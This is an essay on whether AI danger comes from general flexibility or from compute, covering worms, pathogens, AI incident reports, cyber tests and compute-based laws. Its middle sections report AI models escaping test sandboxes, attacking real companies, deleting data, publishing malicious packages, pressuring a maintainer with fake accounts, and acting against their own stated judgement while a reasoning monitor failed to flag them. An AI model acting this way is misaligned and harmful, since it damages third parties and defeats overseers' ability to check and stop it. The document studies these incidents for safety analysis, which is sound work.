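If Ruthenis is right, an AI's behaviour gives almost no warning. He argued in 2023 that a model could master an unfamiliar game by combining games it already knew, so he might not accept even today's ARC-AGI-3 scores as evidence of general intelligence. Perhaps only a dangerously capable AI could pass a harder test, such as founding a new science. He wanted tools that could detect the general mechanism forming inside a network.

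Shah proposed a test of intermediate difficulty, in which developers remove every mention of some scientific field from the training data and see whether the AI can reinvent it. Ruthenis thought this was worth pursuing but doubted that anyone would know how large a discovery to ask for. Without such a test, his view is hard to check, because it and its rivals predict the same gradual progress until it is too late. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he was more convinced than ever that language models would not scale to general intelligence, but he still gave about a 20% chance that they would transform the world or even kill everyone.

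The gradual view predicts partial successes first, like the network attacks that stopped halfway. DeepMind's safety plan relies on gradual progress, which gives developers time to prepare controls for the next abilities they expect. The plan can cope with sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an improvement that tests these limits. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on a set of hacking challenges rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level, though neither model solved any at the top level. The gap between the two models was about as large on ARC-AGI-3, so the improvement wasn't confined to hacking. Outsiders don't know how much extra compute and research went into Astra, so they can't tell whether the improvement was out of proportion to the effort.

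Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument implies that people could fail to recognize a dangerous AI because they were looking for the wrong signs. An AI might become very dangerous without ever being roughly human-like, and while still failing at simple tasks. Tests would have to measure the particular abilities that could cause harm, because a high IQ score or a silly mistake is weak evidence about an AI's other abilities.

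Gradual progress isn't necessarily safe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if AI's capabilities keep growing faster than people's means of controlling it, the gap widens without any jump, though a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that control will fail. Forecasts can also underestimate the pace. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year, and newer models then went beyond that.

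## What makes a threat impossible to stop?

However fast an AI system's abilities grow, people can respond, and unlike a losing chess player, they can change the rules. For example, they might use other AI systems against a dangerous one. If an attack by the dangerous system fails, people can learn from it and make the next attack harder to carry out.

To survive these responses, a threat needs resources to keep going, a way to outlast attempts to shut it down, and a way round new countermeasures. It can manage without them only if it does irreversible harm before anybody responds. Each of these can occur without flexible thinking, although flexible thinking would help:

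| What helps a threat survive | Example without flexible thinking | What flexible thinking could add |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | A computer worm runs on the machines it infects | Earning money, renting computers, recruiting helpers |
| Persistence | Forgotten copies of a worm survive for years | Foreseeing a shutdown and preparing for it |
| Adaptation | Influenza mutates and escapes a vaccine | Getting round an unfamiliar countermeasure at the first attempt |
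| Irreversible harm before a response | A new disease spreads before doctors notice it | Hiding the danger or choosing the moment |

### Worms and epidemics

In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and did little except send copies of itself to random addresses. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, the worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. It took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic clogged the network.

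Nobody could have responded to Slammer in ten minutes, but it was easy to remove afterwards. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine erased it. Installing a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier then prevented reinfection.

WannaCry, a worm that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 2017, had a different weakness. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed an unregistered web address in its code and registered it. The worm turned out to check that address and shut down if it responded. WannaCry had no way to recognise what had happened or remove the check.

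A third worm, Conficker, lasted longer because people were adapting it. It looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses a day, so researchers began registering the addresses in advance. Its creators then released a version that generated 50,000 a day. Long after the updates stopped, copies remained on hundreds of thousands of neglected computers, where they did little harm. Conficker could persist on its own, but it depended on its creators to adapt.

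Diseases can adapt without anybody's help. Suppose that each infected person would infect R₀ others if nobody did anything, and that countermeasures block a share b of those infections. Each case then leads to R₀(1 − b) new ones, and the disease declines if this is below 1, which means that b must be greater than

1 − 1/R₀

Smallpox had an R₀ of about 5, so countermeasures had to block more than 80% of infections. Measles has an R₀ of about 15, which raises the figure to 93%. Health workers stopped smallpox by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Influenza is harder to suppress because it mutates quickly, so vaccine makers have to keep updating their vaccines.

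The influenza virus can evade a vaccine without understanding it, because it makes vast numbers of copies and a few happen to have a useful mutation. More compute can give a computer program a similar ability by letting it run more trials. The adversary that beat the Go program KataGo used this method when it trained again after KataGo's developers had patched the first weakness. But trial and error works only if little is lost with each failure and some small change brings an improvement. If people respond in an entirely new way, a blind search may find no small change that helps.

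People can also make a threat persistent by relying on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how societies might hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose the ability to take them back. This could happen without the systems resisting. If one narrow program handled every bank's payments, people would hesitate to switch it off even if it was doing harm, because they need to be paid. Societies can delegate decisions without losing control if they keep the authority to overrule the systems and have something to replace them with.

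### Harm before anyone responds

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity could recover from and existential ones that would permanently destroy its prospects. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, but societies recovered. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, so prevention would have to work the first time.

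The harm a threat does before people respond depends on how fast it grows and how fast they act. If a threat doubles every d days and the response takes T days, the threat grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the response. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a 30-day delay, but only 32-fold in a 15-day delay. Noticing the problem two weeks sooner could therefore matter more than a better countermeasure.

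A long chain of events gives people more chances to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides an AI catastrophe into stages: something starts the harm, the harm spreads, attempts to intervene fail, and attempts to preserve or restore what is left fail. Breaking one essential link in this chain prevents that catastrophe, although the harm might take another route.

Several safeguards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are five, and each fails one time in five. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about once in 3,000 attempts. But if four of them share a weakness and always fail together, all five fail once in 25 attempts.

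### What biological design tools have done

People who argue that one narrow skill is enough to make AI dangerous take their main examples from biology. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that in under six hours, their drug-discovery software had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones are as toxic as predicted.

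Later tools work with whole genomes. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is a language model for DNA. Its developers trained it on more than nine trillion DNA letters, using roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about seven times as many as GPT-3. To make misuse harder, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Despite that compute, Evo 2 can't rent a computer or persuade anyone to help it, because it only models genetic sequences.

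In another 2025 study, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacteria's resistance to the natural virus, a result that might eventually help doctors treat infections. The study also shows that a narrow tool can help people make something that then reproduces without the tool. But bacteriophages can't infect people, and success with one small, well-studied virus doesn't show that the same approach would work for a human disease.

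Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous orders. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a test of the software these companies use to screen orders. The software had missed many AI-altered versions of known dangerous proteins. After an update, it caught an average of about 97% of the versions the researchers considered most likely to work. They ran the whole test on computers and never made the proteins, so the study did not measure how dangerous the designs were.

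It is harder to measure how much skilled human work is still necessary. In a randomised trial in mid-2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those who could use language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial tested beginners using the models of the time, so it is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a current one.

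In all these studies, people chose the goals, and anyone could have stopped the software by turning it off. But turning it off would not stop a pathogen that someone had already designed with it and released, and the pathogen would spread without any flexible thinking. A narrow AI could therefore contribute to an irreversible disaster even if the AI itself were easy to stop.

### Claude models in real systems

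Unlike biological tools, general agents can take actions themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found, and the company identified a fourth in August.

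In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it had also turned off the cyber safeguards it puts on released models.

| Claude model | What it did | How the attack ended |
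|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The software repository's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour |
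| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |

The first three cases involved only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, but Mythos 5 was persistent. It needed a phone number to register an account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. When these failed, it found a way to register without a number. A worm like WannaCry could not have worked around an unexpected obstacle like this. However, Mythos 5 could not raise enough money for a phone number, so it was a long way from being able to pay for its own data centre.

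Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. For example, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when the researchers showed them the same computer outputs without the rest of the task.

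The researchers also replayed parts of the test with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run but kept attacking in most of the replays, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

Mythos 5's faulty reasoning could also cause a safeguard to fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards for reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. The same mistake had let the model continue, which shows how safeguards that share a weakness can fail together. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. The filters on the released model Claude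 Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

People stopped the testing quickly once they noticed the problem. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the same day it began its review. But the earliest incident was from January, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed anything. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a model had been trying to copy itself to other computers, a response that began months later might have been useless.

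None of the models tried to do so. Anthropic found no coordination between them, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and the search found no other cases as serious.

### AISI's July test

In July, AISI discovered a similar problem with models it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge, with several models. In ten of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, with its usual cyber safeguards off, did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

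In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI (2026) found no resulting real-world harm.

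*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the test. They let the model continue in a simulation, where it couldn't hurt anyone, and separately asked it about the situation.

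After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and wasn't allowed. Yet when it resumed the task it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A new section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three attacks in 25 samples. If a model obeyed such a warning 88% of the time and faced ten separate decisions, it would obey every time in only about 28% of cases. (The researchers note that developers would normally put a rule like this in the model's instructions, where it might work better.)

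Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way.

Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, so nobody can be sure it would behave as well if it thought nobody was checking.

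The gap between an AI's answers and its actions is troubling for anyone trying to stop it. Mythos 5 could describe the harm correctly, so knowing more about the world would not necessarily have changed what it did. An operator who relied on asking the model whether its plan was safe could have been told correctly that it was not, just before the model went ahead.

### A hardened network for $168

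In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security than the one that Claude Mythos Preview first broke through in April, and its builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models attempted it without human help:

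| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

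The test conditions favoured the attacking models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. No security team was watching the network either. Real defenders might have noticed the intrusion, disconnected a machine or changed the passwords, and the model would then have had to adapt during the attack. The test therefore measured whether a model could break into a fixed target, but not whether it could continue the attack once people responded.

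The results still suggest flexibility. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen in its simulated networks. A program that only tried a list of known attacks would probably have failed, since nobody had planted a weakness for it to find. But hacking is familiar to these models, and a strange network is easier for them to adapt to than an unfamiliar kind of resistance would be.

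OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. However, a model could have this dangerous ability without ever resisting its operators.

### How far compute can buy persistence

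At these prices, an attacker with enough money could run the same model repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give more than 99%. At $168 each, 500 attempts would cost $84,000. An attacker could afford that to break into a large company, and wouldn't need a more flexible model.

The calculation changes if the defenders can respond. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting somebody, who then closes the way in. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker can try again. The chance of ever succeeding is

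0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%

This limit holds however many attempts the attacker makes. To do better, the attacker has to improve each attempt, avoid detection or find another way in after the defenders have closed the first. Flexible thinking helps with all three. Using more compute in training might produce that flexibility, but using it to repeat the same attack wouldn't.

The Zero Energy results fit this only loosely. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in less time than GPT-6 Astra, but both cost about $10 or $11 an hour to run, so the newer model didn't succeed by using more expensive computing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and it is unclear whether more hours would have helped.

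A model is also harder to shut down when its developer doesn't control the computers it runs on. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't take back an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The Decoder reports that open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the network that Mythos Preview first completed. A test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI warns that earlier gaps don't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

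If they do, people could keep using a dangerous model whatever its developer wanted. That is a form of persistence, but it would come from the users, and the model would be no more able to resist them than before.

### Flexibility, compute or poor containment?

Poor containment explains how the Claude models reached real targets. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented its incidents, and AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. But better isolation isn't a complete answer, because OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in a test environment that was meant to be isolated.

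Containment also doesn't explain what the models did once they had a connection. They could create fake accounts to put pressure on a maintainer because they had general knowledge of software and people, and could apply it when their first approach failed. If Anthropic had left the chess engine Stockfish running in the same environment for 34 hours, it would have kept analysing chess positions. A worm could have used the connection to spread, but it couldn't have created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer.

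Compute made the long runs possible and helped produce the models' abilities during training. These cases can't show how much compute contributed, because nobody ran an older training method at the same scale for comparison. They are evidence that computing power alone didn't make the difference during the tests, since extra hours wouldn't have helped a system that couldn't represent the internet.

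None of the cases shows an unstoppable AI. The maintainer refused the malicious code, the software repository removed the package, and Anthropic and AISI halted the attacks or the testing that led to them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* would probably class these incidents as "deviation", its least severe band. They are also weak evidence that people could stop a more determined system, because the models were trying to complete an exercise and made no attempt to keep running afterwards.

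A harder test would put an agent in a sealed simulation with a team of people who could change the network, shut down machines and introduce defences that the agent had never encountered. Researchers could give one group of agents more compute and another group more varied training, then see which kept its access longer. They would need a simulation that no agent could escape, and OpenAI's experience suggests that building one is difficult.

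### Why METR judged the risk low

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). The review assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

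Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic did neither and that METR's conclusions stayed the same.

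METR's judgement is reassuring only for models like the ones it assessed. If people are safe because a model isn't capable enough to defeat them, a more capable model needs a new assessment. Safeguards that still worked against a much more capable model would be a better reason for confidence. The judgement also doesn't settle whether compute or flexibility matters more, because either could make a model more capable.

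Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from reversible threats and from irreversible ones. The distinction is useful because monitoring that catches a problem a day later may be good enough for sabotaged code but not for irreversible harm. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its analysis that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

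A second review covers the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had access to much more private information for this review. If AI shortens the time between models, people will have less time to check whether the limits that made the last model safe still apply.

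## What laws and safety plans measure

METR's review covered only one company's models. A law covers every developer, so it needs something simpler to measure. The choice of measure implies a view about where the danger comes from. Lawmakers who limit compute are treating scale as the warning sign, whereas a ban on certain abilities applies even to systems built with little compute.

Three hypothetical systems can show what each measure would catch. The first, a chess engine trained with just over 10^25 operations, is the only one that is clearly harmless. The second is a small biological model that took only 10^22 operations to train but could help an expert create a dangerous new virus. The third is an efficient general agent that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and can break into well-defended networks and do AI research without help.

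### Compute, but only for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so it excludes narrow systems. The Act defines general-purpose models as having "significant generality" and being competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test in July 2025. Its *General FAQ* summarises the test: a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked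 #27* (2025) explains that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Developers use roughly 10^23 operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so 10^23 operations would train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight models, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold falls within that range. An earlier draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

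A test based on compute alone would have covered some game-playing programs. AlphaGo Zero took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, including the games it played against itself, and the Act's preamble does include computation used to generate training data. But AlphaGo Zero produces only Go moves, so it fails the other half of the test. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include one trained specifically to play chess or video games. They also include a model that only transcribes speech, because it can do so few things, even though its output is text. The hypothetical chess engine would likewise stay outside the rules because it is too narrow, however much compute its developers used.

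The invented biological model escapes too. So, apparently, does Evo 2, which generates genetic sequences instead of ordinary language.

The general agent counts as general-purpose but is below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Commission can still decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. These include how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The first two are close to cognitive flexibility as defined here, and autonomy is one of Aguirre's three properties. The Act therefore contains a test that fits the agent, but the Commission can apply it only after somebody notices the agent.

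California also combines compute with breadth. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a foundation model as one trained on broad data and designed for a wide range of tasks. Developers have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, those with revenue below $500 million have lighter reporting duties.

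None of the three invented systems reaches California's threshold for training compute. Nor do most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, if Kaplan's disclosure about their training compute is right, although some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic may still have duties under the law because of a larger model. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation, but it did not foresee that models at the frontier could fall below the threshold.

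### A lower line for biology

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and about their safety tests of it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

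The order gave no reason for making the second threshold a thousand times lower. The difference makes sense only if skill in biology alone is enough to make a model dangerous, even when it is poor at everything else, and if that skill takes much less compute than general ability. AlphaFold is good evidence for the second condition, because it took a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute.

The lower line also rested on a less convincing assumption, that within biology more compute means more danger. AlphaFold changed its field with far fewer than 10^23 operations. Evo 2 took about 20 times 10^23, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people. If they had included them and used the same number of operations, the model would probably have been more dangerous, but the order would have applied to it in the same way. The software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules wouldn't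 have counted as biological, because it worked with small molecules rather than sequences.

The word "mainly" also left a gap. Suppose a company used 10^25 operations to train a model, 40% of them on DNA and the rest on ordinary text. The DNA training would have used 4 × 10^24 operations, 40 times the lower threshold, but the company would not have had to report anything.

The hypothetical biological model, at 10^22 operations, would also have gone unreported. A reporting threshold low enough to include it would have covered a great deal of ordinary research as well.

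### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

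The first definition measures breadth and skill but leaves out autonomy, so a ban based on it would cover a brilliant system that only answered questions. The second is about power over people and doesn't require breadth. In principle a narrow system could meet it, although a system trying to disempower humanity would have to cope with a lot of unforeseen resistance. Sanders and Casar's release summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives a wider version of the first definition. It includes systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so.

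The bill also covers systems that aren't yet superintelligent. According to Reason's critical opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "precursor" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Stan adds that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The bill would ban developing, owning, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six traits, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

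Reason's main objection is that the bill would ban AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced it, they said today's models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account current models have at least two of the traits. Supporters could reply that the bill is meant to ban such models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Sanders saying "slow it down" and reports that several employees of leading AI companies back the bill.

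A more serious problem is that the traits are vague. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason points out that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A narrow program that only designs better chips might also greatly accelerate AI research. In a sense, a spam filter that keeps learning from its users' mail changes its own functions.

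The general agent clearly has two of the traits, so the bill would ban it. The biological model has none of the three described here and would probably remain legal. The chess engine has none of them either, but the bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department had set rules. According to Stan, the sponsors' summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, with no mention of breadth. If that definition is read literally, the pause would cover the chess engine.

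Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the original bill uses this term once, without defining it.

### Testing what a model can do

Several AI companies have safety plans that depend on test results. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracked three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyber attacks, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

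A model reaches "Critical" in cyber attacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent new strategies against well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cyber attacks.

Neither description mentions compute or general ability. A narrow tool that only searched software for flaws might meet the first. The second seems to require some flexible thinking, because a list of known attacks won't supply a new strategy. The framework's only criterion is whether a system can do the dangerous thing, which leaves open how much flexibility that requires.

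The invented agent would reach "Critical" for cyber attacks if it passed such tests against enough well-defended targets. The biological model would also reach "Critical", because OpenAI's definition for biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The chess engine would show no worrying capabilities on any test. All three results would be right, but OpenAI applies the framework only to its own models, and the small laboratory that made the biological model may have no safety plan.

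None of OpenAI's three categories measures whether people could stop a model. OpenAI's framework listed a model's abilities to copy itself and to undermine safeguards as subjects for research, but set no levels for them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does set a level for undermining human control. A model reaches it when it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining that control.

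Ability is much harder to measure than compute. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 fell on either side of 80%, so whether a rule with an 80% threshold covered the model would have depended on the software around it. Models can also behave differently when a task looks like a test. And testing can begin only once a model exists, which is late if the danger begins during development. While OpenAI was testing its models, they broke out of the test environment.

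Some legislators want the government to do more of this testing. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a 2026 proposal described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have federal evaluators check, before a frontier model is released, whether it can do AI research on its own. The evaluators could also ask a company how much of its development work AI completes without human review. They would be measuring one of the traits in the Sanders bill, but the act would not ban it.

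Applied to the three invented systems, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Chess engine (just over 10^25) | Biological model (10^22) | General agent (5 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Not covered | Lighter duties, unless the Commission decides otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
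| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | Paused | Probably not covered | Banned |
| OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI had built the system | No concern | "Critical" | "Critical" |

### Why regulators still count operations

The results for compute look poor partly because the three systems were chosen to be difficult cases. Most of the general models that worried people when these laws were written had used a lot of compute. Compute also gives earlier notice than any test of ability can, because a company can work out the amount before it starts training. A run of 10^25 operations, for example, takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, if the company keeps them 40% busy. The AI Act uses this early notice by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, even if training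 hasn't finished.

Compute thresholds also spare people who couldn't build a frontier model anyway. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that run would cost about $14 million, more than most university laboratories or small companies can spend. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, defended compute thresholds in 2024 for reasons like these. But they saw the thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and thought other evidence should decide what safeguards a model needs.

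As methods improve, a fixed threshold of this kind stops catching the abilities it was meant to catch. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold gain a year is right, an ability that took 10^25 operations to train when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 took 2.8 × 10^23 two years later, slightly less than GPT-3 used. At threefold a year, it would have taken 1.1 × 10^24. The threshold also leaves out the compute people use to run a model, which made a large difference to o3's score on Chollet's puzzles.

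The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as methods improve. But lowering it by a factor of 36 every two years would soon cover many small developers, including those using old methods to build much less capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on scale, so small developers may also gain less from new methods than the sixfold figure implies. The objection is therefore weaker for someone with a few chips than for a company whose computing budget is just below the threshold.

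A lower compute threshold, followed by tests, could catch the general agent. It would do little about the biological model, because the number of operations doesn't measure what a model learned from its data. Companies that make DNA to order would have a better chance of stopping the harm, since an expert who used the model to design a virus would still need someone to make its genome.
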